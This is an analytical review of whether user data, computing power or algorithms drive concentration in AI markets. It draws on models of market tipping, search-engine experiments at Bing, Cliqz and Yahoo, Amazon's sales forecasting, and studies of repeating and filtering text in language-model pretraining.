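D is the firm's share of customers in the previous period, γ measures how hard innovation is in general, and α measures how much user data helps. If γ = 1, α = 0.4, and the two firms have 60% and 40% of customers, the first small improvement costs the larger firm 0.16 per unit of quality and the smaller firm 0.24. The larger firm therefore tends to improve more, which wins it customers and widens its cost advantage in the next period.

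Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that if the firms compete for long enough, the market tips from almost any starting point, meaning that one firm ends up with nearly all the customers. With the numbers above, both firms keep customers throughout 30 periods for at most 6.5% of starting gaps in quality, and throughout 60 periods for at most 0.4%. Once the market has tipped, neither firm innovates much, because the loser knows that the winner can match any improvement more cheaply. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, add that investors who foresee this will not fund a challenger, even one with better technology.

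Prüfer and Schottmüller's model is a serious reply to the claim that flattening curves let followers catch up. In standard models of learning by doing, experience lowers a firm's production costs towards a minimum, and a follower that keeps selling eventually gets there too. In their model, quality has no upper limit, and the firm with more users always pays less for the next improvement.

Tipping can fail for several reasons:

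- **Quality has a ceiling.** The leader then stalls near the top and the follower catches up, as may have happened with smart thermostats.
- **Quality decays quickly.** A firm that stops improving falls behind what customers expect, and the leader has more quality to lose. With the numbers above, the proof works only if a product keeps at least about 90% of its quality from one period to the next without new investment. AI models may become outdated faster than that, depending on how long a period is.
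- **Firms share their user data.** Both then face the same costs, which removes the force that drives them apart.
- **An entrant is far better.** An entrant with the same innovation costs as the incumbent would need more than half the market immediately after entering, while one with much lower costs could start smaller.

The cost formula also leaves out diminishing returns to data. It makes the saving proportional to market share, so the last tenth of customers saves a firm as much as the first. If 40% of customers already supplied nearly all the useful data, the two firms in the example would pay almost the same for each improvement, and data would do little to widen the gap in their market shares. In web search, Klein and colleagues found that extra data helped substantially with rare queries and hardly at all with popular ones, so returns to data can differ within a single product.

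Prüfer and Schottmüller also describe a "domino effect", in which a firm uses data from a market it dominates to take over another. Their example is Google Maps, which benefited from the many searches people had already made about places. In the early chatbot market, however, Google's and Meta's large stores of user data did not give them the lead.

*The Memory Wars* (2025) expects AI markets to tip because an assistant that remembers a user's projects and habits becomes more useful to that user and harder to leave. Even a small loss from switching changes the result of He and colleagues, who assume there is none. Suppose the follower at 0.60 already had subscribers, and each would lose 0.03 in value by leaving the assistant's memory behind. The leader's advantage of 0.02 would not win them over. Memory therefore protects whichever firm already has the users, even if a rival has the better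 model.

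## The case that compute and algorithms matter more than data

Some economists think diminishing returns to data matter mainly because they shift the bottleneck to other inputs. Once extra data stops helping much, developers spend their money on whatever still improves the model, which may be compute, better algorithms or skilled researchers. Market concentration then depends on who controls those inputs. One developer could dominate if no other company can get enough chips, or there could be dozens of developers if chips are cheap and good methods are public.

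### Training costs and the size of the market

Korinek and Vipra point to economies of both scale and scope. The economies of scale come from high training costs and low costs per use. Economies of scope mean that one company can serve several markets more cheaply than several specialists could. Adapting a pretrained model to a field such as medicine costs much less than pretraining a new one, and the same model can plan holidays and look for errors in computer code. A firm that trains a model for only one of those jobs has to recover the whole training cost from one market.

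Spending on computing for frontier models also roughly tripled every year for about 15 years, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, each developer trains one a year, and customers together pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. At most 12 developers can then break even, however quickly the returns to data diminish. If training costs triple each year while that surplus only doubles, the maximum falls to eight after one year, five after two years and three after three years. If the surplus also triples, the maximum stays at 12.

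Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear in 2024 whether costs or profits would grow faster. Revenue has since grown enormously. They put the whole market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. But spending is enormous too. Shilov (2026) reported the purchase commitments of the largest technology companies in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reported that US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024. Much of this hardware will run models for customers instead of training them, so these totals overstate the fixed cost of entry.

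Korinek and Vipra take the rise of xAI as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete near the frontier. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and within 17 months one of its models was among the top three on a popular ranking. However, xAI could also train on posts from Musk's social network, X, so it was not short of data.

### Ties to chip and cloud companies

Few companies can spend that much, so developers have looked for partners or owners who can. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its own models. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for a time, and Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic.

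Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company could use such a deal to put pressure on a developer that competes with its own models, for example by restricting the developer's access to chips. But a company that makes both chips and models doesn't pay another firm's profit margin on the chips, and it may pass some of the saving on to customers.

Computing power also attracts researchers, who prefer to work where they can run large experiments. A newcomer often has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders.

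### Getting around a shortage of data

Developers who run short of human data can train a model in a simulation, have it practise against itself or generate synthetic data. These methods all use more computing power, and Vipra and Korinek conclude that they make computing power a greater barrier to entry. For instance, a newcomer that can't license an archive of legal problems might have a model write new ones, attempt each many times and keep the best answers. The newcomer would no longer depend on the archive's owner, but a rival with ten times as many chips could do ten times as much of this.

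Manne and Auer expect synthetic data to help newcomers. That seems plausible, since it could make a decent model cheaper to build, but it could also make the best model more expensive to build. Vipra and Korinek expected a similar split in the market, with very few leaders and intense competition behind them.

### When a better algorithm beats more data

Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, an unfinished working paper, models how data and algorithms combine. A firm wants to predict something about each customer, such as how funny she likes her films. It has a clue about her, such as what she watched last month, but it has to learn from past customers how the clue relates to her tastes. The value of its predictions is

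V = S / (1 + (1 − S)/(nS))

V is the share of the variation among customers that the predictions account for, and n is the number of past customers in the firm's data. S is what V would be with unlimited data, so a better algorithm has a higher S. As n grows, V rises towards S, but each additional customer adds less.

The table applies the formula to four cases. The formula is an approximation for large datasets, so the rows with 20 customers are rough.

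| Past customers | Algorithm | Variation predicted | Gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Weak (S = 0.1) | 6.9% | 1.27 percentage points |
| 20 | Strong (S = 0.2) | 16.7% | 1.52 percentage points |
| 1,000 | Weak (S = 0.1) | 9.9% | 0.044 percentage points |
| 1,000 | Strong (S = 0.2) | 19.9% | 0.040 percentage points |

With 20 customers, the strong algorithm makes extra data about a fifth more useful, so data and algorithms are complements. With 1,000 customers, it makes extra data about a tenth less useful, so they are substitutes. The switch comes at n = 1 + (2/S − 3)/S, which is 171 customers for the weak algorithm and 36 for the strong one. Once S exceeds two thirds, they are substitutes however little data the firm has.

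In Colla Rizzi's hypothetical example, an incumbent with 1,000 customers and a weak algorithm predicts much less than an entrant with 20 customers and a strong one. Even unlimited data would take the incumbent only to 10%. Colla Rizzi also cites Google Translate, which needed less specialised data after Google switched to neural networks that could transfer knowledge between languages.

Requiring incumbents to share data should help newcomers most in young markets, where data and algorithms are still complements. A firm that is the only buyer of some kind of data, and already has plenty of it, has a reason to overinvest in algorithms, because better algorithms reduce what it has to pay for more data.

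One problem with using the model to argue that algorithms matter more than data is that S also rises when the firm knows more about each customer. Part of what the paper counts as technology is therefore richer data, and an incumbent may well have the richer records.

The entrant's algorithm also has to be better than the incumbent's. In another of Colla Rizzi's models, two firms compete for customers over two periods, but both use the same algorithm, and the entrant has to win on the stand-alone quality of its product. Suppose the incumbent starts with 20 periods of customer data, the entrant has none, and the second period is half as long as the first. Improving the shared algorithm from S = 0.1 to S = 0.2 raises the quality lead that the entrant needs from 0.067 to 0.157. An algorithmic advance that everyone has can therefore protect the incumbent by making its data more valuable.

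Much then depends on how long a developer can keep an advance to itself. Korinek and Vipra note that most AI companies shared their findings about model design quite freely before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that competition has since made them more secretive. They also describe a feedback loop in which a developer with a better in-house model uses it to build the next one faster. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could keep extending its lead without any advantage in data.

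### Who has the computing power

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had the most, according to Epoch AI, thanks to the chips it designs itself.

The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their ownership. According to Epoch AI's data on chip users, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Companies and other users outside these leading developers therefore use a lot of chips, but a newcomer would still have to outbid those users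 to get them.

The largest AI data centres are mostly American. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) lists three Chinese sites among the top 60. In November, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest. They estimated that it was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites they reviewed seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

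The gap will probably persist for some time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

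Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported that China has remote access through foreign clouds to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Figures on domestic data centres therefore understate the computing power Chinese companies can use.

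Even so, capability seems much less concentrated than computing power. Moonshot is only about three months behind the frontier despite China's smaller data centres. OpenAI, which rents its chips, has set far more capability records than Google, which owns the most chips, and Meta's enormous stock of chips has not put it among the leaders. Chip ownership alone seems unlikely to explain this pattern, though better algorithms and copying from the leaders could explain some of it.

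The supply of chips may matter more in future. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used to train frontier models had long grown about fourfold a year. If the largest training runs kept growing at that rate, each would need a larger share of the world's new chips than the last, and fewer developers could run one at the same time.

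### Computing power still needs something to learn from

The main objection to this view is that computing power is useless without suitable data. In the Chinchilla formula, finite size adds only 0.034 to the loss of a model with a trillion parameters, while training on 10 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion lowers the loss by 0.085, more than twice as much. If two developers start with models of that size and these amounts of data, the one with less data can't catch up even by making its model infinitely large.

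A developer can also use computing power to produce data, but this works better in some fields than in others. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, so a developer with more chips can give a model more graded practice in coding. But more chips can't reveal how patients responded to a treatment if nobody recorded it. Vipra and Korinek accept much of this, warning that some substitutes for human data work only in particular fields and that synthetic data can make a model less accurate. The case for computing power as the bottleneck is therefore strongest in fields where a computer can check the answer.

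### Where the three views disagree

If computing power and algorithms are the bottleneck, giving every developer the same data would barely change who leads, but a chip shortage or an export ban could change who leads even if everyone's data stayed the same. Concentration could also rise or fall without any change in the returns to data, depending on whether training costs or revenues grow faster. Better substitutes for human data would make the frontier more concentrated, whereas people who expect followers to catch up think such substitutes will make entry easier.

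Five questions of fact divide this view from the two that start with the data curve:

1. How quickly do returns to data fall in established products such as search engines and forecasting services? A quick fall would help followers, unless the rare cases that need the most data are also the ones customers care about most.
2. How quickly do they fall in language-model training, and how much do the last small improvements add to what a model can do? If they add a lot, the developers that can pay for them could keep the most valuable work to themselves.
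3. Can computing power and money replace scarce human data? If they can, chips become the main barrier to entry. Otherwise, data owners keep their bargaining power.
4. Does user data give a leader a lasting advantage, or can rivals erase it by training on the leader's outputs?
5. Who owns the scarce data, and can competitors lawfully use it? A curve that flattens quickly is little help to a newcomer that can't get the first batch.

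## How quickly returns fall in search, forecasting and online services

The best measurements of how quickly returns to user data fall come from web search. A search engine records what people type and which results they click, and uses these records to rank results for later users who make the same search. Google has about 90% of the world market, so if this feedback loop is strong in any industry, it should be strong in search.

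### The gain from more searches

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They drew a random sample of 43,991 queries (the words a user types) that were not in Bing's records for the previous year, then followed each one for a year, to January 2023, as searches for it built up. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

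Following the same query over time matters because popular queries are often easy to answer. Anyone who types "facebook.com" wants one obvious site, so a simple comparison of popular and rare queries would exaggerate the value of data.

The people who search for something also change over time. When a news story breaks, the first searchers want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date and click nothing. Click-through rates in the Bing logs drifted down as queries aged, which could hide an improvement in the results. Allcott and colleagues deal with this problem by assuming that extra data can affect clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order. In practice, they replace each query's actual click-through rate with a prediction based only on which result is at the top, and measure how that prediction changes as searches accumulate.

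They fitted this curve:

r = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here r is the click-through rate, n is the number of earlier searches for the query, α is the starting rate, and β sets how strongly data affects the rate. θ sets the shape of the curve, which is a straight line if θ is 0, a logarithm if θ is 1, and flattens faster than a logarithm if θ is larger. The estimate of θ is 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03, so the curve is very close to a logarithm.

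On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the data adds the same amount, so going from 100 searches to 200 helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. In the Bing logs, a doubling adds roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), an older study that also followed previously unseen queries, suggests similar returns. Using logs from two large search engines, it found a gain of about 2 percentage points between 300 and 1,900 searches, compared with 1.5 on the newer curve.

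How far a follower lags depends on the shape of the curve. Under the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold lead in data gives a smaller advantage as both datasets grow. On a logarithmic curve the advantage is the same at any size, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's searches stays just as far behind even if both companies grow enormously. The logarithmic curve must eventually stop fitting, because a click-through rate can't exceed 100%, but it fits well from one search to 10,000.

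Allcott and colleagues call their identifying assumptions strong and this part of their work more speculative than the rest. The assumption about clicks would fail if Bing also used the data to redesign the page for particular queries, which seems unlikely. A bigger worry is that few new queries become popular, so the curve for heavily searched queries is partly extrapolated. The main estimate also leaves out anything Bing learns about one query from searches for another, though a version that allows for this gives similar results.

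### Why better results barely change market share

Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 2,354 US desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google. A browser extension recorded which search engine each participant used.

When the researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% of the Google users in it picked Bing. They offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose. At $10, 58% of Google users accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing once the payments stopped. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

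Another group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder afterwards. Two months later, 46% of those who accepted were still using it. Some had come to prefer Bing, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten or were too lazy to switch back.

Google's share depends partly on demand frictions, which keep people from using the product they would choose if they knew both products and were paying attention. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default and that Google users tend to underrate Bing. The effort of switching hardly matters. Removing all these frictions would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, so most people seem to prefer Google.

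Giving Bing all of Google's search data would have far less effect.

| Scenario, allowing for feedback from data | Google's share |
|---|---|
| Current market | 88.9% |
| Google shares its data | 88.9% |
| No demand frictions | 75.7% |
| No demand frictions, and Google shares its data | 75.6% |

Data sharing does so little partly because the extra data improves Bing's results only slightly, and partly because users hardly respond to better results. To measure this response, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they were paying to use it. These people rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share in the group fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that puts the true fall anywhere from zero to 9 points. In their summary for ProMarket, the researchers add that Google users who got the degraded Bing found it only a little worse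 than they had expected.

This makes it possible to estimate the strength of the data feedback loop. When users move from Google to Bing, Bing gets more data, its results improve, and more users follow. In the researchers' model, this feedback adds only about 1% to the original shift. If a policy moved 10% of the market to Bing, the improved results would attract about another 0.1% of the market.

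Allcott and colleagues' estimate leaves out how either company's investment in innovation would change. This matters because in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, markets tip when the firm with more users can innovate more cheaply. Users might also react more strongly to several years of poor results than to two weeks of them. The participants were paid survey-takers, who were richer and better educated than the average American. Still, data sharing matters much less than frictions even if users respond to quality as strongly as the experiment's margin of error allows.

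The payments also show how much people's preferences differ. Offering $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31%, but offering $25 raised it only to 74%. Many users are close to indifferent, while about a quarter would not switch for two weeks even for $25. This differs greatly from models in which all customers agree on which product is better and a tiny lead wins the whole market.

### Common and rare queries

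An average click-through rate can hide large differences between queries. Klein and colleagues studied these differences with Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. Cliqz agreed to rerun the same searches with less and less of its user data while keeping its algorithm fixed. This comes closer to an ideal experiment than following queries over time, because only the amount of data changes.

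The April 2020 experiment tested 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from 0.1% to 100% of what Cliqz had. For 493 of the queries, people rated the results on a seven-point scale without knowing which search engine had produced them.

Results for popular queries stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and raters thought them about as good as Google's. Results for rare queries were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Rare queries each came up only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of the traffic.

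A company can therefore gain little from more data on common cases and still gain a lot from more data on rare ones. Which cases are rare depends on the company's size. A query that Cliqz received once a week might reach Google hundreds of times a week, so Google lacks data on fewer queries. Bing is in between. According to Allcott and colleagues, 38.7% of its searches are for queries that came up fewer than 100 times in a year.

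The two studies' results for popular queries may be compatible, even though the Bing curve keeps rising and the Cliqz curve goes flat. On the Bing curve, five times as much data adds only about one percentage point to the click-through rate. A seven-point rating scale could easily fail to detect an improvement that small, so the Cliqz curve may still be rising slightly where it looks flat.

Engine size probably explains much of the difference on rare queries. On a logarithmic curve, going from one search to ten helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Cliqz was at the start of the curve for most of its traffic, so a little more data would have helped it a lot. Bing has already made those early gains on many more queries.

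Klein and colleagues argue that their results are conservative, because Cliqz would have ranked results even worse if it had also retrained its algorithm on the smaller datasets. However, their way of removing data may exaggerate its value for rare queries with very few clicks, making the curve look steeper than it is. To simulate having half the data, they halved the number of recorded clicks on each result and rounded down. A result with one click therefore always lost it, whereas a random half of the data would have included that click half the time.

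The experiment also doesn't show how good Cliqz would have become with Google's data, because it only involved removing data. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

### More users or more history for each user

A search engine can collect more data by attracting more people or by learning more about each person. Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, a working paper later published as *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied how the two interact. They used about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010, made by 29 million users for 67,000 different terms.

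One study compared search terms whose users had long records with terms whose users had short ones. Among terms that started the month with a click-through rate of 25% and then received about 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points where users had long records and by 4.8 points where they had short ones.

Schaefer and Sapi's explanation is that a click is more informative if the search engine can identify who made it. Without users' search histories, Yahoo could learn only which result most people searching for "python" preferred, but with some history it could learn that programmers want one page and snake owners another.

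In both groups the gains fell as searches accumulated, but longer histories raised the whole curve. A company that measures its returns by adding users, while holding constant what it knows about each one, will therefore underestimate what a leader gains from data. A rival with as many searches but shorter histories would learn more slowly from each new search, so a leader may have an advantage even on the flatter part of its learning curve.

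One weakness is that the histories were not randomly assigned. Frequent users may search for different things, and results for those searches may improve faster for other reasons. The recorded histories were also very short, averaging 4.8 searches per user in the "long" group and 2.8 in the "short" one, because Yahoo supplied only a sample of one month's traffic.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, seem to have found the opposite. Under pressure from a European data-protection group, Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search records from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing went from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If the older records had been valuable, losing them should have made results worse and led more people to try again on another search site. Chiou and Tucker found no sign of this in British web traffic data.

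This is weaker evidence against returns to data than it looks. The companies mostly made old records anonymous, for example by removing internet addresses, so they could still learn which results people had clicked. The measure is also crude, as Chiou and Tucker partly acknowledge, because somebody who gets a slightly worse answer may not search again. The estimates are imprecise too. Each search site in the data received an average of 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine, and over the longest period studied, the margin of error for Bing's change allows an increase of about 0.23 percentage points, more than a quarter of that average.

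Both studies can be right. A search engine may get most of what it can use about a person from a few recent searches, so a record from a year ago would add little. A newcomer could then build useful profiles within months.

Retail forecasting offers a similar comparison. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's forecasts of how much of each product it will sell. They separated the number of products in a category, N, from the number of weeks for which Amazon had sold a given product, T. Statistical theory suggests that the forecast error should fall in proportion to

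1/√N + 1/√T

To halve the part of the error that depends on time, a forecaster therefore needs a history four times as long. If Amazon has 25 weeks of sales data for a toaster, it needs 100 weeks to halve that part of the error and 400 weeks to halve it again.

Bajari and colleagues found in a 2018 working paper that Amazon's forecasts improved with more weeks of data, but with diminishing gains. Having more products in a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. Data on a thousand other kitchen appliances, for example, apparently did little to help Amazon predict sales of a toaster. The forecasts also improved for reasons unrelated to either kind of data, probably because Amazon introduced better models.

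A smaller retailer that has sold the same toaster for as long as Amazon might forecast its sales about as well, although its weekly figures would be smaller and more erratic. Amazon can't collect weekly data any faster than the smaller retailer can, and it has to start again with every new product. However, the evidence comes from a single company and doesn't show how much a better forecast lowers costs or attracts customers.

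### Losing access to a leader's data

*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) measures the value of a leader's data another way, by taking it away from a follower. The follower was a large Chinese technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. About 100 million people used the feature each month. The company mixed its own suggestions with others it bought from China's leading search engine.

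The experiment covered 2.39 million users over 108 days in 2021. A random half of them stopped receiving the leader's suggestions and clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the other half. The effect was greater among heavy users. The company lost less than 1% of clicks on the top search result, because a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces those clicks by only 1.85%. People searched as much as before.

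The loss also shrank, from about 8–9% in the first three weeks to around 4% by the end. Lei and colleagues think this happened because users who no longer saw the leader's suggestions clicked on the company's own, which gave it data to improve them. In support of this, they found the loss was smaller for queries people had already searched for many times. They also checked whether users had simply got used to worse suggestions, but the loss shrank among new users too.

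So a leader's data is useful to a follower, but relying on it can slow the follower's own learning. A one-month trial would have made the leader's data look about twice as valuable as it was over the longer term. Even the later figures may overstate the lasting loss, because the system serving the affected users learned only from those users, about 1.2 million of 100 million. If the company had stopped using the leader's data for everyone, it would have collected its own data much faster.

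A newcomer with a few thousand users would recover more slowly, if at all. The company also bought finished suggestions instead of the search records behind them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the leader's data from that of its algorithm, and some of the 4.6% may come from better software.

### How much carries over to general-purpose models

These numbers probably don't carry over to general-purpose models. A search engine depends heavily on past clicks for the same or similar queries, and Amazon's forecasts depend on the history of each product, but a general-purpose model can apply what it learns from one task to many others. It may answer a new legal question because it was trained on text about related cases, so a company trying to catch up might need much less data on rare questions than Cliqz did. Klein and colleagues suggest that rivals may be competing through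 better algorithms when they add language models to search, as Microsoft did with a version of ChatGPT in Bing in 2023.

Search engines collect billions of clicks, which are easily collected signs that a result was useful. Chatbot users often leave without showing whether the answer was right. But when a programmer accepts or rejects a model's code, the record contains far more information than a click, so returns to such data could fall more slowly.

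AI customers may also care more about quality than search users do, because an AI agent's failure after several hours of work is harder to remedy than badly ordered search results. Search users can look further down the page, which may be why reversing the order of results had so little effect on Bing's share.

The difference between common and rare cases is more likely to carry over to frontier AI. A model's average score may stop improving while the model still gets better at unusual tasks, and some of the most valuable work is unusual. Demand frictions probably carry over too. Many Google users had not tried Bing, and many ChatGPT users may likewise never have tried a rival for long enough to judge it. ChatGPT's large share of users is therefore poor evidence that its developer has a data advantage.

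The best way to find out how quickly returns to user data fall would be an experiment that only a large AI developer could run. The developer would train several copies of one model with the same algorithm and computing power, but on 1%, 10% or all of its user records. To separate the effect of more users from the effect of longer histories, some copies would learn from the complete histories of fewer people and others from short histories of everyone. The developer would test each copy on common and rare tasks separately, then randomly assign customers to the copies for several months and record who left and how much they were willing to pay.

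If the copy with 10% of the records kept nearly all its customers, the leader's data would give the leader little protection against a follower with a tenth as many users. If the copy lost mainly the customers with rare and valuable tasks, the data would protect the leader in the most profitable part of the market, even though the average learning curve looked almost flat.

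## How quickly returns fall in language-model training

Language models learn mostly from public text that any developer can collect, unlike search engines, which learn from records that only they hold. The Chinchilla formula predicts that each further improvement takes much more text than the last. Yet figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that pretraining improved faster in 2026 than in the years before. The best experiment on the sources of such gains points to better collection and filtering of public text, which depends more on skill than on owning data. However, that experiment used very small models.

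### How much public text is left

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if their datasets kept growing at the usual rate. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite the same group's estimate of the total stock, 200 to 500 trillion tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the web grows roughly linearly while computing power for training grows exponentially. Good code, mathematical and medical text, and writing in languages other than English are especially scarce.

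The estimated period has now begun, but outsiders can't tell whether the text has run out, because the leading developers don't publish the size of their datasets. The size of their training runs gives a rough idea. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, and often far fewer.

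Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10^26 operations would use 18 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the estimated stock. But developers often train a smaller model on much more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The same number of operations would train a model with 100 billion parameters on 167 trillion tokens, which is close to the low end of the estimate. A developer that wants small models could therefore run out of new text well before one that wants large models.

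Good text runs out sooner. Mohri and colleagues cite DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset that keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens by the same rule. Its developer can train on the good text several times or accept worse text.

### Training on the same text repeatedly

Muennighoff and colleagues worked out in 2023 how much repeated text is worth. Their formula, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, is

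D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of extra passes over them after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would help the model as much as all these passes combined. R* determines how quickly repeated text loses its value, and was estimated at about 15 in the 2023 experiments.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
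|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the dataset | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 times | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 times | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times | none |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the results as showing that four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, that useful gains continue up to about 16 passes, and that there are no gains after about 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds that further passes can make a model worse through overfitting, in which it memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere.

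Repeating data helps a follower whose data disadvantage is moderate. Suppose a leader has 20 trillion tokens, a follower has 5 trillion, and their models are the same size. If each trains on its text once, the follower's loss is higher by 0.037 under the published Chinchilla constants. If the follower trains on its text four times, that text is worth almost 19 trillion fresh tokens and the gap shrinks to less than 0.002. Both developers then process 20 trillion tokens. The leader could repeat its text too, but it would have to buy more computing power for a smaller gain. A follower with only 1 trillion tokens is much worse off, because repetition can't make them worth more than about 16 trillion fresh ones.

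The formula is less reliable for very large models. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that if a model grows while its dataset stays the same size, overfitting starts sooner and the best number of passes falls towards one. But developers usually give larger models more text overall. When the paper tested this case with code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, the best number of passes hardly depended on how much of the training mix was unique, high-quality text. A developer can therefore find a reasonably safe number of passes on a small model before paying for a large one.

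Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the Chinchilla equation fits training on repeated data poorly because it adds the effects of model size and data separately. An equation that links the two fitted much better. They also reduced overfitting by hiding random parts of the text from the model during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times the unique data. The method is published, so any developer that is short of text can use it.

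### Whether to filter the text

Many developers prefer repeating high-quality text to adding lower-quality text. For example, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained its models on four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which studies German-language models, cites evidence that up to ten passes through strictly filtered text can beat a single pass through ten times as much unfiltered text.

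Mohri and colleagues found the opposite for developers with enough computing power. They trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on what was left of it after each of five standard filters. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the full sample than on most of the filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the full sample after enough passes. These larger models even learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, probably because shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together.

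These results are compatible because the best filter depends on the computing budget. Junk crowds useful material out of a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can learn the useful material anyway. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter could beat a common one at about 10^30 operations. Most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26, which is ten thousand times smaller, so filtering probably still helps at the frontier. The estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. If it holds, a developer with far more computing power will be able to get more out of the same free archive than its rivals.

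### Better data or better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much of the progress in pretraining came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a public model recipe, which combines a model design with the training methods known at the time. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. By 2025, collections such as Ultra-FineWeb were drawn from the whole web, with a trained classifier selecting the text most likely to improve a model.

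Patel and Han then trained models that combined recipes and collections from different years, with up to 10^19 operations of computing. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because comparing losses would have been misleading for models trained on different kinds of text. The scores are noisy, so they repeated training runs with different random starting points.

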